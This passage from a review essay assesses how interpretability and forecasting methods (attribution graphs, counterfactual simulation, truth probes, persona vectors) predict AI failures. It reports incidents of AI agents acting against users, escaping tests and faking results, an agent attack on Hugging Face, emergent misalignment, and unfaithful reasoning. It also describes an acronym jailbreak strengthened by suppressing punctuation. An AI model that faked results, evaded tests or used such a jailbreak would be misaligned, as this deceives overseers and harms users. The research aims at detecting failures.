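Outsiders also have the problem that real conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examine whether publicly downloadable conversations could be used instead. Other failures may be discovered only after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses a reasoning model to find unknown kinds of failure from how users respond to them. This method can find failures that testers didn't think of, but only after at least one user has experienced them.

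### Which cases become public

We can learn almost nothing about how often tests work from two misses and two catches. When a test misses a failure, users complain or a victim investigates, but a developer who catches one in testing can usually fix the model without telling anyone. The public heard about the GPT-6.1 Astra case because OpenAI had already planned a launch.

Suppose developers' models have 100 serious faults in a year, and testing catches 95. The developers quietly fix 94 of those and publicly shelve one model because of the remaining one. The five faults that testing missed reach users and make the news. Someone who relied on the news would see five misses and one catch, and might conclude that tests miss five out of six serious faults.

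Case reports can also undercount the failures that testing missed, because some are never discovered. A slightly sycophantic update might have stayed in ChatGPT for months. Rare or concealed failures are especially likely to go unnoticed, so these cases can't show how common they are. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Collecting more incidents would reveal more ways models can fail, but it wouldn't measure how often they fail.

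Much of the evidence also comes from the company whose tests failed. OpenAI wrote its own account of the sycophancy episode, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the attack. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where noted. But METR also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

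The biggest gap in this evidence, for the dispute about mechanisms, is the lack of a comparison group. There is no public record in any of these cases of a second team examining the same model's activations and making its own forecast before the outcome was known. So we can't say whether such a team would have caught the sycophantic update, or missed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra that ordinary tests found.

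## Single-case analyses: tracing one error to its internal cause

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The researchers studied the model's internal computation to find out why it guessed in one case and declined in the other.

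To explain an error like this, an investigator has to find the computational step that produced it, then show that changing that step changes the output. METR couldn't do this for the attack on Hugging Face, because it had no access to the main model's activations.

### Scores, highlighted words and the model's own account

A failure rate can't identify the step, because it contains no information about any one case. A map of influential words helps a little more. To make one, an investigator calculates how much each word in the question contributed to the answer and highlights those that contributed most. "Karpathy" would presumably be among them, since the model responded differently to another name. But the map wouldn't show whether the model had learned a false link between Karpathy and that paper, or had recognised the name and then guessed. A developer would repair these faults differently.

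The scores on such a map can also be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts them as faithful only if they predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and only if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Deleting "Karpathy", for example, leaves the question broken, so a strange answer may be due more to the broken question than to the missing name.

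A tester could also ask the model to explain itself, but its explanation may not match the method it used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how it got there, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Its internal features suggest a different method. Some estimated the sum as roughly 92, while others computed only its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95 without carrying the 1.

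Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to do sums and learned to explain them through different processes. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training data, which needn't match how it does the sums itself.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that has little to do with sums. In one academic citation, it helped the model predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A tester who found a fault in this feature would therefore have reason to check citations as well as arithmetic, which she would not have learned from the model's own explanation.

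Sometimes the written account is accurate. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the analysis suggested that it did the calculation it described. But another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't calculate directly, and the user suggested a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and claimed that the cosine was 0.8. If this analysis was right, changing the user's suggestion should change the working. The researchers tried several suggestions, and the working consistently arrived at the suggested answer.

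### How researchers build an attribution graph

These findings come from attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that lead from one input to one output. Lindsey and colleagues introduce these graphs with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer.

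The researchers first build a substitute for the model by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about 235 were active for a typical token. To work out what a feature stands for, they read passages that activate it.

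In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original model answered correctly but without high confidence. The substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

The researchers therefore correct the substitute for each prompt they study. They add "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The corrected substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. However, nobody can interpret the error nodes, and two models with the same output can use different mechanisms.

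The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 2. An arrow of −0.5 from another feature would reduce the total to 1.5. The total of all incoming arrows determines whether and how strongly "say Austin" activates.

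Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the less important parts of the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand. The finished graph for the Dallas prompt contained two routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct, and the model seems to have used both.

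The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The last step is to test that hypothesis by intervening in the original.

| Intervention on the Dallas prompt | Effect on the original model |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | It names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | It gives a word that is not a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | It answers "Sacramento" |

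The California result is especially persuasive, because memorising the sentence would not explain why the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers also labelled and grouped the features before they saw the results, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically by comparing the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another with the effect of switching the first feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made matching changes to the substitute model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore be a good guide to neighbouring steps but a poor one to the whole route from question to answer.

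### Why the model invented a paper

Before the Karpathy example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport various people play. It answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise.

The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Any conversation between a user and an assistant raises the activity of a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name raises it further. A familiar name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

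Several of the same "known answer" features were active for the question about Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to name a paper. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to turn off the model's default refusal, even though the model couldn't name a paper he had written.

This explains why the model answered, but it explains less about why it chose that paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the paper was a plausible guess for someone known for work on deep learning.

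The researchers conclude that their account of the default is also incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Their explanation suggests that the model should be most likely to invent answers about people whose names it recognises but about whom it knows little. A tester could check this from outputs alone, by comparing error rates for obscure, fairly well-known and very famous people. Lindsey and colleagues traced only one invented paper in detail, so we don't know how many invented answers have the same cause.

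### Gaps in the graphs, and newer methods

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One reason for the failures is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with three answers labelled A, B and C. The model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that it said "B" because it attended to option B, but not why it attended to that option.

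Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added this missing step in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They found "correct answer" features on option B that later parts of the network attended to. When they suppressed these features on B and activated them on another option, the model's answer shifted toward that option.

Another problem is that an ordinary graph shows only active features. The invented paper depended on "can't answer" features being inactive when they should have been active. The researchers found these features by comparing questions about known and unknown people. An investigator who doesn't know what should have happened may have no suitable comparison.

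Unusual inputs are even harder to trace. Ameisen and colleagues tried to work out how the model responded to a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the model's refusal. This seriously limits the method's use in explaining unanticipated failures, many of which involve inputs unlike those used to train the substitute.

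Some newer methods do without the substitute's learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through the neurons in a model's MLP layers. They measure how well a circuit works by replacing the activations outside it with their averages. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb after a subject such as "the parents", the circuit's faithfulness is

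(m for the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m for the full model − m with everything averaged)

Suppose the full model scores 10, the model with everything averaged scores 2, and the circuit scores 9.6. The circuit recovers 7.6 of the 8-point difference, so its faithfulness is 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on this task. The team also found neurons for the steps from city to state to capital, and altering them changed the model's answer. But faithfulness is averaged over many sentences here, so the circuit may still describe individual ones badly.

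Other researchers are trying to reduce the manual work. In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a program groups neurons with similar roles and a language model describes each group. Another model uses the description to predict which inputs activate the group and which outputs the group promotes. On the task about capitals, predictions based on the automatic descriptions were about as accurate as those based on human descriptions for inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and more accurate for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The method also found groups of neurons responsible for the harmful medical advice that Llama 3.1 8B gave in response to a prompt.

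Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have also replicated and extended the original work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies graphs to models that process both images and text, although human experts still have to derive the final circuit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses graphs to look for written reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation.

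Interventions still have side effects. *DifFRACT* (2026) used graphs of image generators to choose which features to change to correct a bias in the colours of objects. This worked better than choosing features that were merely active at the same time, but on one of the generators, the intervention destroyed the object about a third of the time. Preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggest that a feature's connections to later parts of a network predict whether changing it will alter the model's behaviour, which could help researchers choose better features to change.

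### Mechanisms that led to untested failures

An explanation is more useful if it reveals a failure that nobody has seen. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. This one hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to give the forbidden information, then refused at the start of a new sentence.

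The graph suggested that starting a new sentence helped trigger the refusal. The researchers reasoned that the model might carry on if it never finished a sentence, so they told it not to use punctuation. This made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. Their account of the mechanism was far from complete, because the graph left out an important part that ran through attention.

An older example concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found that some of its neurons responded to the same subject whether it appeared in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written word. This suggested that a written word might substitute for the object. When the researchers put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

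In another case, people had already noticed that language models often can't repeat a single word many times and eventually produce unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the unusually large amount of attention that later tokens give to the first token in a text. This attention pattern normally helps the model produce fluent text.

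The model has to recognise the first token before it can treat it differently, and repetition interferes with this. In the first attention layer, a token takes in a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The first token has only itself, so if its information is v, the average is v. Now suppose that a later token and everything before it are the same word. With weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which add up to 1, the average is

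a₁v + a₂v + … + aₙv = v

The repeated tokens look like first tokens to the next part of the network. Even if the text begins with something else, that opening contributes little to the average after enough repetitions. The repeated tokens then attract the attention that normally goes to the first token.

If this explanation is right, different tokens should cause the same failure when the first attention layer treats them alike. Yona and colleagues found sequences without repetition that disrupted the mechanism in the same way. Someone with only the outputs could have tried variations on repeated words, but would have had little reason to try these sequences. Yona and colleagues also used their knowledge of the mechanism to make a targeted change to the model, which largely fixed the problem without harming general performance.

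### A warning sign during training

Internal evidence might also reveal a change in behaviour before tests do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They found that training on bad advice in one area, such as health or car maintenance, could also produce it. They then compared the model's activations before and after the harmful training and found several features that had become more active. One was associated with text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave,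 and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in a misaligned one.

The researchers also trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. In some cases, the feature became more active at a share of bad answers too low to raise the misalignment score on their behavioural test. A developer monitoring the feature could have noticed the problem earlier than one relying on that score. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

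This is one of the better arguments for monitoring activations during training. However, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so the feature may not warn of an unrelated problem. A more sensitive behavioural test might have detected the change just as early. For instance, Jones and colleagues' elicitation probabilities can rise well before a bad answer appears in an ordinary sample. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation.

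### Can anyone understand a large model this way?

Critics doubt that individual explanations will add up to much. Lindsey and colleagues concede that they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in their successful cases, and they describe the complexity behind simple answers as "massive".

Backup mechanisms make an error harder to trace. To stop a model from repeating a name that appeared earlier in a text, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They suspect that other heads were taking over. When they kept the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

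An investigator can therefore switch off the real cause of a failure, see no change and wrongly rule it out. A developer who repairs only one of the mechanisms may also see the failure return.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this approach is probably misguided. A large model can take up a terabyte of storage, and they doubt that anyone can compress its workings into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They prefer to study broad patterns of activations inside the model that correspond to concepts or behaviours, rather than reconstruct the model from its smallest parts. For example, the feature that became more active in OpenAI's misaligned models would be useful even if nobody could trace the circuit it belongs to.

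Investigating one failure doesn't require a compact description of the whole model, just as a mechanic can trace a breakdown to a blocked fuel line without describing the combustion in every cylinder. The comparison makes AI researchers' work look a little too easy, because engineers design engines with separate parts, while many mechanisms in a neural network overlap. But Yona and colleagues found a short, testable explanation for a failure in models with billions of weights.

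A more fundamental objection is that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning nobody can predict exactly what they will do without working through every step. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without simulating every day until then, but ecologists generally have no such shortcut for a forest. Beckage and colleagues, in *The Limits to Prediction in Ecological Systems* (2011), argue that we can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight without becoming better at predicting it.

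The same may be true of AI agents, whose behaviour depends on what they find in their environment and on one another. An attribution graph of one agent's first step would hardly have shown that about 700 agents would join an attack on Hugging Face. To know exactly what such a system will do, developers may have to run it in a realistic environment, but they can't reproduce every environment in advance.

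Irreducibility rules out exact shortcuts but still allows some useful predictions. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Similarly, Yona and colleagues could predict that certain sequences would disrupt a model without knowing what text it would produce instead. The punctuation trick is an even clearer example of a partial explanation leading to a correct prediction.

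A partial explanation is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because the model may also fail through mechanisms that nobody has found. Lindsey and colleagues say their method could easily miss a dangerous computation.

### The cases that researchers publish

Nearly all the examples here are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their own as a biased sample. These cases can't show how often the method works, just as public reports of AI failures can't show how often models fail. The estimate that the method works about a quarter of the time is a better guide.

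Even that estimate may be too high. Lindsey and colleagues found it hard to put a precise number on their success rate, and they judged whether an explanation satisfied them, not whether it was correct. Many of their prompts were also short and simple, such as one about the capital of Texas. A failure that puzzles a developer is likely to be harder to explain than the model's answers to such prompts.

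This doesn't invalidate the individual explanations. The evidence that the model used a "Texas" step is the same whether or not the researchers failed with three other prompts. But they may also have selected among the interventions within each case. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. If a useless intervention had an independent 5% chance of appearing to work at each of 20 layers, it would have a 64% chance of appearing to work at least once. An answer as specific as "Sacramento" is very unlikely to be luck, but a slight change in the probability of a word might be.

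Selection matters even more for predictions of new failures. The apple, the missing punctuation and the non-repeating sequences all came from correct predictions, and researchers have little reason to publish a prediction that an unusual input would break a model if the model then handled it correctly. To learn how often such predictions are right, researchers would have to record all of them before testing.

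## Prediction trials: forecasting errors on unfamiliar inputs

In a prediction trial, researchers score every forecast, including the wrong ones. They give a model thousands of questions, use some signal to rank its answers from most to least likely to be right, and then mark the answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports trials that tested whether knowing a mechanism helps predict which answers are right when the questions look different from those the researchers studied.

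### Locating a variable

One of their tasks is to judge whether a price lies within a range, as in "Does the following item cost between $5 and $12? Item: $9." A person would make two checks:

P: is the price above the lower bound?
Q: is the price below the upper bound?

The answer is yes only if both are true. Earlier research had found that a language model solved the task in much the same way, so Huang and colleagues looked for P and Q in the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights.

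They used a method called distributed alignment search. It runs the model on two questions that it answers correctly and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If that part lies along a single direction w, of length 1, the altered activations are

h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁)·w) w

where h₁ comes from the question being altered and h₂ from the other one. Suppose the first question asks whether a $3 item costs between $6 and $10. P is false and Q is true, so the answer is no. If the researchers copy in P from a question where it is true, the answer should change to yes. The search adjusts w, or several directions at once, until as many transplants as possible give the expected answer. It located P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

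### Testing a new question on old ones

Counterfactual simulation uses these locations to predict whether the model's answer to a new question is right. The researchers copy P from the new question into a set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. The score is

number of expected answers / number of transplants

If P is true in the new question, the model should now answer yes for the $3 item. If nine out of ten transplants give the expected answer, the score is 0.9, and the model has probably made the comparison properly. If unfamiliar wording has disrupted the comparison, the transplants should give the expected answer less often. The researchers do the same for Q.

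They then replaced the dollar sign with another currency sign, which cut the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. These are the AUCs for predicting which answers were wrong:

| Method | Dollar sign | Other currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| The model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the question's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |

Confidence here is the probability the model gave to the first tokens of its answer. The probe was the best method on the familiar dollar questions but the worst on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who chose a method by its results on dollar questions would have picked the wrong one.

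The figure of 0.856 comes from a version that checks only whether the altered run ends in yes or no, but another version, which uses the probabilities of the first tokens, scored 0.624, no better than confidence. Llama answers this question in free text, and knowing which word to look for made a large difference. Huang and colleagues also left out an obvious alternative, asking the model the same question several times and counting how often its answer changes. This would have been a fair comparison, because counterfactual simulation needs repeated runs too.

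### Ten unfamiliar settings

The full study covered five tasks and changed each in two ways. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. In one task, the model had to pick out the name that appeared only once in a sentence. When the researchers switched from common American names to Chinese ones, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for confidence. When they rephrased the question instead, the last-token probe fell to 0.444, worse than guessing.

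The advantage grew as the questions became harder for the model. In another task, Llama had to name a city's country after seeing two worked examples, both from the same country. The researchers varied which country that was.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC of confidence | AUC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
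| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The model's confidence predicted its errors well enough on Vietnamese examples that nobody would need to look inside the model. Confidence was much less useful on Surinamese examples, but counterfactual simulation predicted errors there just as well as before.

Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, with an AUC of 0.810 compared with 0.785. Huang and colleagues point out that the exam covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, which share little except the format. They knew something about how the model selects an option, but not how it solves the problem. Confidence also did better, with an AUC of 0.931 compared with 0.860, when the researchers told the model to pretend it had never heard of Harry Potter and then gave it longer passages from the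 books to identify.

### How far the result extends

All ten changes left the task the same, and a new currency sign or some typing errors are much milder than many of the unexpected inputs a deployed model receives. The researchers also picked tasks whose mechanism was at least partly known. Some were so simple, such as deciding whether 9 lies between 5 and 12, that a short program could mark the answers perfectly without anyone inspecting Llama's activations. The method would be valuable on tasks where nobody has the right answer to hand, but researchers usually understand the mechanisms for those tasks least.

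Most of the evidence comes from one model. Huang and colleagues tested three others on the task about cities, but skipped counterfactual simulation on the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model, because it required too much computation.

The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This doesn't distort the AUC, but it makes the forecasts look more useful than they would be in practice. A predictor with an AUC of about 0.86 might catch 77% of wrong answers and flag 23% of right ones. If the model is 91% accurate, 1,000 answers include 90 wrong ones. The predictor would flag about 69 of those and about 209 right ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

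Finally, the model has to process the new question before anyone can make the forecast. The method could stop a wrong answer from reaching a user, but a developer could not have used it to learn in advance that currency signs cause errors. She also has to anticipate the task, though not the change of currency, because she needs the mechanism the model uses for that task and a stock of questions the model answers correctly.

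### A second team tries it on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested the same methods on a harder task. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged, with a single yes or no, whether their own programs were correct. Their verdicts were only moderately accurate, at between 57% and 74% with correct and incorrect programs weighted equally. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts were right.

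They trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on another. They included a value probe, a less compute-intensive method that Huang and colleagues had also proposed. It reads the located part of the activations directly, without transplants, and takes a clear yes or a clear no as a sign that the verdict is right.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
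|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat the best conventional method by an average of 0.042, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Probes on randomly chosen directions did much worse, so locating the right directions mattered. The transplants added nothing, since reading the located activations worked just as well. For gpt-oss, neither of Huang's methods had a statistically significant lead.

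None of the methods predicted errors reliably when the benchmark changed. When the researchers trained predictors on Qwen3-Coder's answers to algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks, every method that used activations scored between 0.45 and 0.49, while confidence scored 0.55. This is discouraging for predicting unanticipated failures, because the practical tasks were still ordinary programming.

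Huang and colleagues found that the better a set of activations controlled the model's answer, the better it usually predicted errors, though they also saw exceptions. Campos and colleagues found a stark exception in gpt-oss. In some layers, transplants produced the intended verdict at least 91% of the time, yet value probes on the same activations had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58. A researcher can therefore locate the activations that make a model answer yes without learning whether yes is correct.

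When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, Qwen3-Coder's predictors scored about 0.62 in a new language. Much of the advantage therefore came from identifying problems on which the model judges badly, rather than individual bad verdicts. ADeLe, which rates what a question demands, also identifies difficult questions, but without using activations.

A related method measures how large an intervention on a model's internals must be to change its answer. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) reports that correct answers took larger interventions to change, on average, than wrong ones for every model and dataset tested, though the size of the difference varied. On questions about popular misconceptions, both right and wrong answers were hard to change, so a model that has thoroughly learned a myth may show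 no internal sign of uncertainty.

### Probes for truth

Counterfactual simulation requires a separate investigation of every task. A probe that could detect false statements on any subject would be far more convenient, and researchers have spent several years looking for a "truth direction" in models' activations.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes on Llama 3.3 70B with AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie they were trained on. But when a probe trained on one particular form of lying was tested on other kinds of truth, its AUC fell to about 0.28, meaning it ranked true and false statements the wrong way round more often than not. A probe trained on examples of every kind did well on all of them. Training on many kinds helps a developer detect the falsehoods she expects, but she can't include examples of kinds she hasn't thought of.

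The choice of layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements and tested on negated ones. Some early-layer probes were almost perfect on the plain statements and almost perfectly wrong on the negated ones. They may have learned to detect that two things belong together, such as Paris and France, in which case they would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes in the middle layers classified both kinds of statement correctly. A developer who tested only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

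It can even be hard to say whether a probe has failed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published results with what a program could achieve from the wording alone. In one test, probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another are applied to statements that one number is smaller than another. A program trained only on the wording got every answer wrong, presumably because reversing the comparison reverses the truth. The published probe was right 7% of the time on Llama 2 13B and 55% of the time on Llama 2 70B. Although 55% is little better than guessing, it is well above the program's score of zero, which suggests that the larger model's activations contained something about truth that the wording didn't supply.

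Other results are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks, although probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's sets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on the exam itself. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for medical questions mostly still worked after a change in register (such as from formal to plain language), but negation and a change in the source of the text caused failures.

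Probes therefore seem to work on tasks that resemble the ones they were trained on. The trouble is that researchers mostly find out which tasks resemble each other by testing the probes. (Probes for deliberate deception raise further problems, which planted failures can help to study.)

### Sparse autoencoders

These failures may occur because an ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. If researchers first broke the activations down into the model's own concepts, a probe built on those concepts might generalize better to new inputs.

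A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to do this. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(Ah + a)
ĥ = Bf + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses A, B, a and b to keep both the difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ and the total activity of the features small. A sentence about a sick child might activate only a few of the many thousands of features, including those for illness and childhood. The transcoders that researchers use for attribution graphs are similar, but they reproduce what a layer computes rather than the activations they receive.

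Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, which made it a promising tool for finding unanticipated failures. A researcher could look through a misbehaving model's features and notice one she would never have thought to probe for.

Results for prediction have been disappointing. Two 2025 studies, one by researchers at Google DeepMind and the other by Kantamneni and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*), compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with plain probes and found no overall advantage for the features. A developer who already has labelled examples of a failure therefore doesn't need to train an autoencoder. These results are less relevant to a developer without labelled examples, who can't train a plain probe.

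The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several faults that would make autoencoder features unreliable for forecasting. Some features never activate, and others duplicate one another. A general feature can also stop activating on cases that a narrower one covers. For example, a "dog" feature might not activate for poodles, so someone monitoring it would miss them. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds can also find different features, which makes it harder to believe that any one set consists of the model's own concepts.

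### Forecasting the effects of training

The forecasts above concern single answers. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how training on a particular set of examples would change a whole model.

They start with a trait such as sycophancy, and collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, which they call a persona vector. To assess a set of training examples, they compare each example's answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

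average of (h for the training answer − h for the model's own answer)·v / |v|

A large positive result means that training on the examples would move the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues found that this number, which they can calculate before training, predicted how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards.

This is a true forecast, because the misbehaving model doesn't exist yet. It could also reveal problems that are hard to see in the training examples, such as the subtly bad medical advice that can cause emergent misalignment. But someone has to think of a trait before they can build a persona vector for it, as with a test or a probe. A developer should also check whether a language model could give the same warning by reading the examples.

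### A forecaster that reads only text

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to predict another model's behaviour without trying to explain it. Their Behavior Forecaster reads a question together with the other model's written reasoning and answer, then predicts what that model would do in slightly different circumstances.

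The trained forecaster predicts which parts of a question a model's answer depends on. Suppose the model answers that a claim is true in ten runs out of ten, but in only three out of ten after the researchers delete one sentence from the question. The answer's sensitivity to that sentence is 0.7. The forecaster also predicts how often the model would repeat its answer if asked the same question again. Measuring either quantity directly takes many runs, but the forecaster needs to read only one.

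The main target was OLMo 3 7B Think, a model that reasons at length before answering. In one trial, the researchers trained the forecaster on factual claims but held back one category, claims about numbers. They compared its predictions for that category with those of two much larger models that read the same material. The figures are Spearman correlations, which measure how well a predicted ranking matches the true one (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

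| Forecast by | Sensitivity to deletions | Repeating the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.565 | 0.311 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.463 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.322 | 0.223 |

The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation, not counting its training. It did less well on datasets absent from its training, where its correlations ranged from 0.368 to 0.650 for sensitivity and from 0.005 to 0.242 for repeated answers. The lowest of these is no better than guessing. A little extra training on the new dataset helped in every case. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how well the method works on very different tasks.

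The forecaster reads only text, but it isn't purely black-box, because it begins as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts and the researchers therefore needed the weights. The correlation for sensitivity in their main experiment fell from 0.723 to 0.534 when they started from random weights, and to 0.245 when they left the copy unaltered and trained only a small predictor on its activations. Nobody had tried to locate a mechanism in those activations, so the last result doesn't show that white-box methods fail.

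The forecaster's predictions also come without explanations. It might help a doctor by showing that a chatbot's advice depends heavily on one line of the patient's notes, but it wouldn't show why that line has so much influence.

### Why there is no winner yet

Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation predicts whether a model's answer is right, while Levy and colleagues' Behavior Forecaster predicts whether it is stable, so a chatbot that recommends the same wrong dose every time would count as stable. The two trials also used different models, tasks and measures of success, so 0.856 and 0.565 are not comparable. Huang's team did not test counterfactual simulation against a trained text reader, and Levy's team did not test the Behavior Forecaster against counterfactual simulation. Neither trial involved anything like an AI agent breaking into another company's systems.

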